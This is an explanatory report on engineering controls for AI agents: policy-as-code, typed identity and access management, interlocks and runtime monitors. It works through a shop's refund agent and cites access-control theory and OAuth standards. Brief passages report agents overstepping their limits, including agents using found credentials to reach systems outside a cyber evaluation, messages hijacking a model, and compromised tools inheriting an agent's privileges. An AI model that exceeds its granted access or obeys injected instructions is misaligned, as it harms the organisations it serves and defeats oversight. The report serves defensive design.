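# Policy-as-code, typed identity and access management, interlocks and runtime assurance for AI agents

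## What the four controls are and where they act

Policy-as-code, typed identity and access management, interlocks and runtime assurance monitors are four engineering controls on AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and chooses its own next action. It can send an email, change a record or pay out money without a person typing the command. All four controls sit outside the model. They act on its requests, not its training or reasoning, so an action takes effect only if other software, which the agent cannot rewrite, allows it.

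In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe an agentic system as a model combined with tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. They add that some systems can create sub-agents for parts of a task. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. An agent that moves money is a borderline case under that advice, which makes it a good test of the controls.

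For example, a shop might let an agent handle refunds. The agent may refund up to $500 on a customer's own order if the order is under 30 days old. A larger refund on such an order needs a person's approval. Eight copies of the agent, called workers, run in parallel, and together they may pay out no more than $10,000 a day.

### From the model's output to an effect

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's application sends the message to the model, along with the name, purpose and input fields of each available tool. The model's answer contains a tool call, a structured request for software to do something. The format varies by provider. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and *Handle tool calls* document one common form, in which the call contains an identifier, the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a standard text format for named values. Here the name might be "issue_refund"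 and the arguments order 4471 and $180.

At this point no money has moved. The model has only produced text and, as Anthropic puts it, "never runs anything on its own". The shop's application reads the arguments, calls the payment provider with the shop's credential, and sends the outcome back to the model under the same identifier. The model may then make another call, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason. One response can contain several calls, so each call needs its own check.

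Controls on agents depend on the separation between a request and its execution. A forbidden request is a violation attempt, and it becomes a realized violation only if a program carries it out. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) therefore places run-time checks at the tool-dispatch boundary, the point in the application where software can still inspect a call before it has any outside effect.

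For some tools, the shop cannot run its own check before each call. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the application usually learns of such a call after it has finished. The shop can keep those tools switched off or rely on whatever checks the provider applies.

Where the boundary does exist, a decision point returns "allow" or "deny", and an enforcement point passes the call on or refuses it accordingly. (Koch's version has a few more possible results, including sending the request to a person and rewriting it.) Separating the two components lets one set of rules serve many tools, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend centralised decision points for each action. They also describe how an attacker who arrives later can exploit an old "allow" if the application checks only once, at start-up. Even a correct decision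 offers no protection if the application can reach the payment provider by another route, so every action must pass through the enforcement point, a requirement called complete mediation.

### The place of each control on the path

Identity and access management (IAM) determines whose authority a call uses. Every request has a principal, which is the person, organisation, program or agent in whose name it is made. The six agencies recommend that each agent be a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. To illustrate the danger of overly broad privileges, they describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments, all of which is logged as the work of a trusted agent. Security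 engineers call this pattern a confused deputy: a program with high privileges acts for someone who has few. In the shop, a worker's request should carry both the worker's identity and the customer's, because otherwise software cannot check whether an order is the customer's "own order".

In typed identity and access management (IAM), principals, actions, resources and delegations have declared types, so software rejects a malformed grant or request before it considers any rule. For example, it rejects a refund request with a customer number in the order field, or a delegation with no expiry date if the type requires one. "Typed IAM" is this report's term, not a standard product category, so a builder should look for these properties rather than the label.

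Permissions attached to an agent's identity can still allow too much. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an update agent has write access across a company's file system so that it can install patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. A rule that checked who was asking would have blocked the deletion. This is also why the ten identity tenets from NIST, the US standards institute, separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets.

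Policy-as-code consists of authorization rules, kept as versioned, testable text, that a program evaluates to decide each request. The shop's main rule permits a refund when the order belongs to the customer on whose behalf the worker acts, the order is under 30 days old, and the amount is at most $500. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) gives a similar rule in Cedar, a language for writing such policies. It permits an agent to put finished software into production when the tests have passed and cover at least 80 per cent of the code, the change has two or more approvals, no review comments remain open, and a security scan has found no critical or high-severity flaws. The program denies everything else by default. The same facts always produce the same answer, so an auditor can rerun the decision later.

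An interlock makes an action impossible until a stated condition holds. A microwave's door switch, for example, prevents the oven from running until the door is closed. For refunds above $500, the condition is a recorded staff approval for that order and amount. Until that record exists, the payment service does not release the money, whatever the model writes and however often it retries. Approval lifts only the $500 limit, so the order must still be the customer's own and under 30 days old. In Koch's worked example, a procurement agent similarly needs human approval for purchases above €5,000.

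The daily limit is harder to enforce because it applies to the whole run, so checking each call separately can miss a breach. Suppose the workers have together refunded $9,600 by late afternoon. All eight look up that total at the same moment, and each then refunds $400. Each refund would fit under the limit by itself, but the day ends at $12,800. Koch points out that an agent can look harmless at each step and still produce an unacceptable sequence. A runtime assurance monitor watches the running system and hands control to a simpler, trusted backup before the system crosses a limit. The shop's backup might be a mode in which the workers only draft refunds and staff issue them.

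The table follows five requests through the shop's controls.

| Request | What happens | Control that acts |
|---|---|---|
| $180 on the customer's own order, 12 days old | The shop pays | All four let it pass |
| A call to change a price, a tool outside the agent's grant | Refused | Typed IAM |
| $180 on another customer's order | Refused | Policy-as-code, using the identity that IAM supplies |
| $620 on the customer's own order, 12 days old | Waits for staff approval | Interlock |
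| $180 on the customer's own order, with $9,900 already refunded that day | Goes to staff as a draft | Runtime assurance monitor, which has already switched to the backup |

The four controls are separate functions, but a real system may combine them in fewer components. In Salfeld-Nebgen's deployment rule, the two approvals are one line among several, so a single policy acts as a decision rule and, as long as the agent has no other way to deploy, also as an interlock.

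### The reference monitor

The four controls all derive from an idea in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel assumed an attacker who already had a legitimate account. It concluded that the defence had to lie in whatever controls the execution of arbitrary programs.

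It proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, programs or devices against a list of what the user or program may do. You can picture the list as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, device or other program), and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter it has defeated it. It must always be invoked. If the designers suspend the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must be tamper-proof and verifiable themselves. Finally, it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Trial attacks could not replace this analysis and testing, because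 they could find flaws but not show that none remained. Every known team of hired attackers had so far broken in.

The study applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a simple kind of reference monitoring. But programs relied on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Attackers had penetrated it several times.

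An agent's application can fail in the same way. Suppose the shop checks every refund request from the model but keeps a maintenance script that calls the payment provider directly. That script is then part of the security apparatus, and someone has to verify it as strictly as the checker.

The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), separates authorization, which represents what each user may do, from controlled execution, which holds running programs to those permissions. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* still makes much the same distinction, between a specification of access and the monitor that enforces it. Anderson also insisted that the operating system should have only a user's own access when acting for that user, which is close to the remedy for a confused deputy. For example, an agent working for a customer should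 be able to reach that customer's orders but not other customers' orders.

The scheme suits language models because its check does not depend on the program's intent. The check is the same whether the model is working as its developers hoped, has misread a message, or is following an instruction hidden in an email.

The 1972 concept fits agents imperfectly. A table of standing permissions doesn't record past events, so interlocks and monitors have to keep track of pending approvals and running daily totals. Refund rules also depend on facts such as who placed an order and when, which are stored in a database much larger than any checker. A small, correct checker can still approve a bad refund if the date in the database is wrong. Anderson left user identification, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware outside the concept, and for the refund agent, the order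 database belongs outside it too.

### Institutional design and the need for a baseline

An institutional design is a system of roles, rules, monitoring, sanctions and appeals meant to govern many agents. In the shop, it might assign some agents to pay refunds and others to review them, reduce the budget of an agent that breaks the rules, and let a customer contest a refusal. It is modelled on how human organisations govern people when they cannot inspect every decision.

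Suppose the shop introduces all of this at once, together with a payment service that refuses any unapproved refund above $500. Unapproved refunds above that amount fall to zero. The reviewers and sanctions may have contributed, but the payment service alone would have had the same result. Without a baseline, the shop may credit the institution with a gain that came from a simple check inside it.

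Salfeld-Nebgen's model joins the two closely. It is modelled on human institutions. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug, for example, needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. In the software version, independent services sign statements that each precondition holds, and the agent, which has no authority to execute the action itself, takes them to a hub. The hub verifies the signatures and then evaluates a default-deny Cedar policy a few lines long. Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept but does not compare it with a simpler arrangement. If a trial did find fewer bad deployments, the cause could be the independence of the signers, the short policy, or simply that the agent no longer holds the credentials.

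A fair comparison would run the same agents on the same tasks under the four controls alone, then add the institution and measure the difference. Both arrangements need access to the same information. Salfeld-Nebgen argues that a run-time check cannot judge an action whose correctness depends on something missing from its context, such as whether a licence is still valid. A baseline without this information would do worse for a reason unrelated to roles or sanctions. The same caution applies to existing experiments on institutional rules for agents.

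The comparison should also count attempted violations separately from realized ones. A gate at the payment service blocks a forbidden refund but does not by itself stop the model from requesting one. Counting attempts will show whether sanctions lead the workers to request fewer forbidden refunds, even where the gate already keeps realized violations at zero.

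## Sorting rules by whether a control can enforce them

The shop cannot build any of the four controls until it has rules that a program can check. It usually starts with fears instead: a worker pays out a large sum by mistake, a complaint never gets a reply, an email gives away a stranger's address, or the agent talks a customer out of money the shop owes. Written as rules, these become:

- No refund above $500 without staff approval.
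- Every customer eventually gets an answer.
- No reply reveals another customer's data.
- The agent acts in the customer's interest.

Of the four rules, a program can enforce only the refund limit as written. To be enforceable, the promise of an answer needs a deadline, and the privacy rule needs a stricter rule in its place. No program can fully check whether the agent acts in the customer's interest.

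### From a feared outcome to a checkable rule

Koch rewrites each requirement as seven items: the actor, the type of action, the resource affected, the precondition, the control's decision, the evidence recorded, and the person accountable. For the refund limit, a worker issues a refund from the shop's payment account. The precondition is a matching approval record, and without one the control sends the request to staff. The control logs the approver and the time, and the head of customer service owns the rule. Rewriting rules this way also exposes weak ones. For example, "acts in the customer's interest" doesn't specify an action or a precondition.

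The definition of the action needs the most care. Schneider warns in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a rule against sending messages works only if "send" covers every way the program can send one, however obscure. The shop also gives customers value through store credit, discount codes and free replacements. If "refund" means only a call to the refund tool, a worker can give away $620 in credit without breaking the rule.

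Listing hazards systematically can produce far more candidate rules than anyone will build. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) ran an automated hazard analysis on an assistant for medical records and got 5,138 candidates. They had first planned to recover rules from the examples of good and bad behaviour in existing tests for agents, but the examples conflicted. In one test, a sales agent was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a lead was qualified "considering recent discussions", but to answer a nearly identical question that began "after assessing recent discussions". No single rule fits both, so a person has to decide what the rule is.

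### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it observes a program step by step and halts it just before a violation. Such a monitor has no information about the steps the program will take later or might have taken instead. In his terms, a run is the sequence of steps that a program takes, possibly without end, and a policy is a test on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. From the monitor's limits he derived three conditions on any policy it enforces:

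- **The policy judges each run by itself.** There is a test p such that the system satisfies the policy exactly when p(r) is true of every run r it can produce. The monitor has only the present run to go on, so it cannot apply a test that needs the others.
- **A violation is permanent.** If p(t) is false for a finite run t, then p is false for every continuation of t. The program might stop right after t, so the monitor cannot let t happen in the hope that later steps will repair it.
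- **A violation shows after finitely many steps.** If p(r) is false, there is a number i such that p is already false for the first i steps of r. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a point at which to halt the program.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property in the technical sense, meaning that any violation can be identified at a definite point in a single run and no later step can remedy it. No monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

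The refund limit qualifies because the violation happens when the money leaves without approval, and a later approval does not change that. The monitor can be simple. Schneider describes it as an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. His example forbids sending any message after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits both. Reading a file moves it to a state that does not permit sending, so the monitor halts a program that tries to send. For the refund limit, each large refund starts as "not approved", a state that does not permit payment, and staff approval moves it to one that does.

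The theorem has two practical consequences. Monitors that run side by side enforce all their rules at once, so the shop can build and test a separate monitor for each rule. Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule it implies, but it causes false denials, in which the control blocks actions it should have allowed. In the extreme case, a monitor that never lets the agent start satisfies every such rule but also prevents the agent from paying any refunds.

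### Deadlines, and monitors that can act

"Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, not a safety property. No finite run shows a violation, because an answer could still come however long a customer has waited. In Schneider's example, a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken payment to do anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing.

A 24-hour deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because any violation then happens at a definite moment. But a monitor that can only halt the agent still cannot enforce the rule, because the deadline can pass while the agent is halted. Schneider's conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can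 enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can refuse the login, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because a tick completes the violation. A builder can test any rule the same way by finding the step that completes the violation and checking that the control can refuse it.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) showed that a monitor able to insert actions of its own can enforce many rules that require a program to release a resource by a fixed point, provided the monitor receives a signal when the program stops or time runs out. In the shop, a timer could send a holding reply after 23 hours and pass the conversation to staff. As long as the email service works, this control guarantees that a reply goes out in time, but not that the reply helps.

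*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses a monitor, called an edit automaton, that can also suppress actions. It appears to accept the program's actions but holds them back until the whole sequence satisfies the rule. Databases handle transactions in a similar way. Suppose the shop requires a ledger entry after every refund. A refund without its entry breaks the rule, but the next step can repair it, so the rule is not a safety property and a monitor that only halts cannot enforce it exactly. An edit automaton holds the refund until the worker has written the entry, then releases both.

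Ligatti and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, edit automata can enforce every safety property and a wider class that they call renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if the endless runs that obey it are exactly those that return to a compliant state infinitely often. The ledger rule meets this definition because the books balance after each pair of steps. The promise of an eventual answer does not meet it, because in a busy shop a new customer may always write in before the previous one has heard back. Everyone gets an answer in the end, but someone is always waiting, so the monitor never reaches a point at which the run so far is compliant. The shop therefore needs the deadline even with the stronger monitor.

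Suppression also has a limit that matters for agents, because they choose each action from the result of the last one. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the response, and then decide not to have sent it. If the control holds a refund but reports success, the agent will tell the customer that the money is on its way, so the control should report the refund as pending.

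### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose a worker tells Ann that her parcel will be late. The conversation alone may not show whether this reply reveals anything about Ben, another customer. To find out, the shop would have to repeat the conversation with everything the same except Ben's data. If the reply changes, it carried information about him. (With a language model the comparison is harder still, because the reply can vary even when the data do not.)

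A rule about a whole set of runs, such as this one, is a hyperproperty. It breaks Schneider's condition that each run can be checked against the policy by itself. Removing runs never violates a safety property, but here halting some runs can create a leak. If the monitor stops the worker only when Ben's account is under a fraud review, Ann can learn about the review from getting no reply.

A rule can cover several workers without being a hyperproperty. The shop can treat all eight workers as one system with one run, in which total refunds pass $10,000 at a definite moment. The privacy rule is a hyperproperty because it compares what happened with what would have happened.

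*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives algorithms for checking several runs together, whether they arrive in parallel or one after another. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) shows how to prevent violations when a known number of runs happen in parallel. Customer conversations arrive one after another, with no fixed number. The 2022 paper proves that no algorithm can handle every rule it considers in that case, but it offers methods for restricted rules and partial guarantees.

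For the shop, a stricter rule is more practical. The control enforces an access rule that implies the privacy rule, an approach Bauer and colleagues call conservative enforcement. If the worker can read only Ann's records, it has none of Ben's data to reveal. This fails if another route, such as memory shared between workers, brings Ben's data into the conversation. The access rule also blocks some harmless replies, such as an average delivery time across other customers' orders. Labels that follow data through the system can make the restriction more precise.

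### Rules that need judgement

The rule "The agent acts in the customer's interest" doesn't specify an event that a monitor could detect. Koch offers a rubric for deciding whether a requirement suits a runtime control.

| Criterion | Favours a run-time control | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The control must act before the harm occurs | People can assess the harm mainly afterwards |
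| Observability before the action | Software can read the facts it needs | Critical facts are missing or emerge later |
| Determinacy of the rule | The rule is crisp | The rule needs open-ended interpretation |
| Judgement | The decision needs little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can correct the action later |
| Clarity of evidence | Logs show what the control did and why | The evidence is ambiguous |

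The refund limit scores well on every row. The rule about the customer's interest scores poorly on determinacy and judgement, and often on observability too, since the shop may not know what the customer needs. Koch comes to a similar conclusion about a requirement that a procurement agent rank suppliers fairly, and leaves it to careful design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

Koch presents the rubric as a heuristic and has not tested it. Its observability and determinacy criteria affect whether a program can check a rule at all, while timing and reversibility affect how much an immediate check is worth. A builder should settle whether a check is possible before considering its urgency, because a program can't do even an urgent check without the necessary information.

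Parts of a vague rule may still be enforceable. The shop could require workers to offer money back before store credit whenever an order qualifies for a refund. But such substitutes can fail to serve the original rule's purpose. Hong and colleagues discuss a rule that an airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A program could block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That is easy to check, but a customer who writes "you owe me for this delay" gets nothing. The shop should therefore keep the broad rule for its audits and not report passing the narrow check as proof that it has met the broad rule.

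### The present request and the history of the run

Checkable rules also differ in the information they need. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ), where A is the agent's identity, P is the path of its steps so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a state shared by all the organisation's agents. The function gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would violate the policy, although most of the practical rules the paper discusses need only a yes or no.

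A ban on changing prices needs only A and s\*. A ban on emailing outsiders after reading customer files also needs P. A list of permitted tools cannot enforce this second ban, because the agent may need both the email and file-reading tools for legitimate work. The daily refund limit needs Σ, because a worker's own path doesn't include the refunds the other seven have paid.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a short summary of the path that the control updates after every step, so it does not have to reread the whole path before each action. The summary includes entries such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. It serves the same purpose as the state of Schneider's automaton. Which of the two kinds a rule belongs to therefore depends partly on what the shop stores. Staff approval is a past event, but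 once it is recorded in a database, the control can look it up just as it looks up the date of an order.

Shared state is harder to keep accurate. Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the company Kyvvu, describe a Kyvvu product in which copies of the shared state can briefly differ. They acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. The eight workers who all read a total of $9,600 would be such a case, so a spending limit needs a total that the system updates before it releases the next payment. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments on how well path rules work.

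### How many rules a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents. In 49 of them (61 per cent), the agent receives no security or safety requirements. In one, for example, the agent is expected to refuse to forge a passport but is never told that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 (24 per cent) give only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the key term. Altogether, 85 per cent contain no verifiable requirement. Of the other 12, five were too unclear to classify, two had verifiable rules only for single tasks, and five had verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. These figures cover researchers' tests, and companies may write better rules for their own agents.

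The group then sorted the requirements for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, an in-car assistant and the medical records assistant. The benchmark for the medical assistant had no security or safety policy, so the researchers had language models generate one. After setting aside sentences that placed no usable requirement on the agent, they judged 93 of the remaining 126 rules (74 per cent) enforceable by ordinary program code: 42 of 51 for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant.

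Simple checks are enough for 88 of those 93 rules (95 per cent). The most common check compares a tool call with stored facts, for example by confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it. Others reject malformed output, require a fixed confirmation step or use a prepared reply. The remaining five rules, all medical, need a control that tracks the order of calls or the flow of information. The rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense.

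The 74 per cent figure is a rough guide. Excluding the machine-written medical policy raises it to 86 per cent, but leaves only 69 rules from two agents. The researchers also did not implement ten of the medical rules counted as enforceable, because they lacked the necessary expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units. The percentage also gives every rule equal weight, whether breaking it would cause an awkward reply or a dangerous prescription.

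The small number of history rules seems to conflict with Kaptein and colleagues' argument that the violations organisations care about lie in sequences of actions. The agents' tools probably explain much of the difference. An airline agent that can only look up and change bookings cannot read a confidential file and then email it to an outsider. An agent with more tools can combine them in more ways, so it will probably need more history rules.

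This is one reason the result may not carry over to general-purpose agents, which browse the web, edit files and run commands. The sample of three included no general-purpose agents. None of the 55 benchmarks for such agents stated verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, while five of the 25 for specialised agents did. If an agent has only a few fixed tools, its builder can list every action that a rule must cover. But a single command-line call can run a script that reads a file and sends it elsewhere, and a control that checks one call at a time registers this as one step. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem.

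The right rule also changes with the task. Deleting a folder may be what one user wants but a disaster for another. Someone would have to write new rules for each task, which Hong and colleagues consider impractical for users and unreliable if a model does it. The refund agent avoids most of these difficulties because it has few tools and one job. If the shop gave it a command line to tidy up spreadsheets, its refund rules would no longer cover everything it could do.

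## Giving agents identities and typed permissions

To apply the shop's refund rule, the decision point must identify which worker is calling and for which customer, and the model's output is poor evidence of either. The worker's software therefore sends a token with each call. A token is a short record of who is acting, for whom and with what permission, and it is signed by a service the shop trusts. Suppose the shop also runs an orchestrator, an agent that reads incoming messages, starts the workers and assigns each one a conversation.

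### Registering the agent and its owner

The shop first creates a directory entry for the agent. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends that every agent have an owner, a purpose, limits on its access and a lifecycle that ends in retirement. If an agent instead logs in as the employee who launched it, it can reach everything she can, and nobody reading the logs can distinguish her actions from the agent's.

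Manual registration does not suit an agent that exists for a single task. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that if a person has to register each agent before it acts, people will skip the step or run agents outside the system to avoid the delay. The shop can avoid this by registering each kind of agent once. The head of customer service owns the "refund worker" entry, which lists the maximum permissions any refund worker can have. Each copy then gets its own identifier automatically when it starts.

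A directory also omits the agents that nobody registered. Oswal and Cadeddu propose finding them by comparing the code that creates agents, the deployments that run them and the credentials the organisation has issued. Code that nobody deploys is harmless, but a program with a valid credential and no matching code needs investigating. Both work at Aurite AI, which has built a standalone scanner for this comparison but has not yet connected it to the running system. Their paper explains the design and its drawbacks but does not measure results.

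### Credentials that last minutes

Worker 3 now has to prove that it is worker 3. A fixed API key, the usual quick solution, proves only that the caller has the key. NIST's *Back to the Future* notes that such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. OpenAI agents did something similar in July 2026, when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber security evaluation. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the agents found working Hugging Face credentials, shared access information and exploited vulnerabilities to get into systems outside the evaluation.

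SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that lets a program prove its identity without a stored secret. When the program starts, an identity service on the same machine collects facts about it, such as which software image it runs and under which service account. These facts come from the operating system or cluster software, not from the program itself. If they match a registered entry, the service issues a credential containing the program's identifier. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, which uses this kind of workload identity, credentials expire within minutes and the platform keeps reissuing them.

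The worker presents the credential when it opens an encrypted connection, and the decision point should take the caller's identity from that credential. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if the decision point instead reads a name from the request text, "the agent chooses its own principal."

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A related protocol, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), requires the caller to sign each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. These protections are easy to undo. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, points out that a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new short-lived tokens, is a long-lived secret if it sits in the same environment. It is safer still not to give the agent credentials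 at all.

An agent can hold a genuine credential and still behave badly. If a customer's message takes control of the model, the identity service will keep renewing the worker's credential because the worker is still running the registered software image.

### Recording on whose behalf the agent acts

In Thakker's view, a request needs a second identity only when the agent is working for a particular person. An agent that sorts support tickets works across all customers, so it runs as itself. An agent that proposes infrastructure changes for an engineer carries her identity as well as its own, and may do only what both are allowed to do.

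The refund worker handles one customer's request at a time, so it needs both its own identity and the customer's. But allowing only actions that both could take themselves would block every refund, because a customer like Ann cannot make payments from the shop's account. The shop has to define Ann's permission as what she may request, which is a refund on her own orders. The worker may refund up to $500 on any order, so together the two permissions allow a refund of up to $500 on one of Ann's orders.

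OAuth, the most common family of standards for delegating access online, has a procedure for combining two identities in one token. RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), defines it. In the shop it works like this:

1. Ann logs in, and the shop's login service issues a token with her as the subject.
2. The orchestrator sends Ann's token and its own credential to the token service. It receives a new token in which Ann is still the subject and an "act" field, short for actor, contains the orchestrator.
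3. The orchestrator gives this token to worker 3, which repeats the exchange with its own credential. In the resulting token the "act" field contains worker 3, and a second "act" field nested inside it contains the orchestrator.

The same standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token has no actor field and the request looks as if Ann made it herself. To get usable logs, a builder has to configure the service to issue delegated tokens instead.

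Under RFC 8693, a service that receives the token may base its access decision on the subject and the current actor, but not on earlier actors in the chain, which are included only for information. So if the shop wants to refuse refunds that passed through a suspect orchestrator, the token service has to apply that rule when the worker asks for the exchange.

The subject field also holds only one person. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, by consultants at Infosys, notes that an agent may act for several principals within one task. If the shop recalls a faulty kettle and refunds 200 buyers, the agent needs either 200 tokens or a separate permission to act for the business.

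### Requesting a typed permission

Ordinary OAuth permissions are scopes, short labels such as "refunds:write", which permits refunds of any amount on any order. RFC 9396, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), replaces the label with a structured object whose type determines which other fields it may contain. The token service must refuse any type it does not know and any object that does not fit its type.

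For the broken kettle, worker 3 requests permission to refund up to $180 on order 4471. The token service confirms in the order database that 4471 is Ann's, then issues this token:

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The shop's token service | The payment service checks this issuer's signature |
| sub (subject) | Ann | The customer on whose behalf the worker acts |
| aud (audience) | The payment service | Any other service must reject the token |
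| act (actor) | Worker 3, with orchestrator 1 nested inside | The current actor and the one before it |
| iat and exp | Issued 14:02, expires 14:07 | Limits the token to five minutes |
| jti | A unique identifier | Lets the payment service recognise a token it has already accepted |
| cnf (confirmation) | A fingerprint of worker 3's key | A thief also needs the key |
| authorization_details | Type: order refund. Action: issue. Order: 4471. Maximum: $180 | The typed permission |
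| authority_version | 41 | The shop's own addition, used for revocation |

The type catches malformed requests, such as one with "all" in place of an amount. It cannot catch a mistake that has the right form. If the worker confuses order 4471 with 4417, both are valid order numbers, and only the lookup shows that 4417 belongs to someone else. The token does not replace the refund policy either. The decision point still has to check that the order is under 30 days old. (Cedar's type checker looks for comparable errors in the text of the policy itself.)

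### Narrowing authority at each delegation

When the orchestrator delegates to a worker, the worker's authority should be no wider than the orchestrator's. RFC 8693 does not guarantee this, because it leaves the contents of the new token to the token service. The service therefore needs an exact test of whether the worker's authority is within the orchestrator's.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, supplies one. Authority A is no more permissive than authority B, written A ⪯ B, if A is no wider than B in any dimension that the rules govern. It follows that B allows every request that A allows:

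{q : q ⊨ A} ⊆ {q : q ⊨ B}

Here q is a well-formed request, and q ⊨ A means that q satisfies every limit in A.

Suppose the orchestrator is allowed to arrange refunds of up to $500 on any of Ann's orders. A token for up to $180 on order 4471 is narrower and passes the test. A token for up to $600 on order 4471 fails because its amount is higher, even though it covers fewer orders. A service that compared only the number of orders would issue that token by mistake.

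RFC 9396 offers no general method for comparing two permissions, because the meaning of their fields depends on the service that uses them. Typing makes comparison manageable because the service can write one rule for each type. For the order refund type, the shop checks that one permission has the same customer as the other, no additional orders, no higher maximum and no later expiry. A program can't compare free-form labels such as "refunds:write" and "support:basic" this way because they have no fields.

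Even a correct comparison of each token with its parent doesn't limit the combined amount that several tokens from the same parent allow. If the orchestrator gives three workers a token each for up to $180 on order 4471, every token passes, but together the workers could refund $540. The payment service has to keep a total for each order, just as it needs a shared total for the daily limit.

### Revoking it

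The simplest way to revoke a short-lived credential is to stop renewing it. It then remains valid for at most one lifetime. For the refund token that is five minutes, long enough for a worker in a loop to issue many refunds. Revoking the orchestrator's token may also leave the worker's token valid, because token exchange does not closely link the two. The shop has to arrange for revoking a token to also revoke any tokens derived from it.

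Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch on every request, so a revocation takes effect at the agent's next action. The check has to be fast because it delays every request. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* reports survey figures from Kiteworks, a security vendor, in which 60 per cent of organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

A kill switch that only refuses new requests does not stop actions the system has already approved. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order, but while the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit. Shajari's design gives the agent's authority a version number that increases whenever that authority changes. The order carries version 41 and the current version is 42, so the last checkpoint rejects the order before it reaches the market.

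The shop can do the same with the authority_version field. A $180 refund gets approval at 14:03 and waits in a queue. A minute later the head of customer service lowers the workers' limit to $100, which raises the version to 42. Just before paying, the payment service compares the approval's version with the current one, finds that they differ, and refuses the refund. The comparison and the payment have to be one indivisible step, or the limit could change between them. Shajari tested stale-order rejection only in trading, with a simulated broker, so the results show the mechanism can work but not how it performs in a live business.

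The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, warns about identities that remain after an organisation retires an agent and about unused credentials that still work. It also describes "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorization stays the same. If the shop switches the "refund worker" entry to a more capable model, its owner should review the permissions before the next worker starts.

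### The confused deputy

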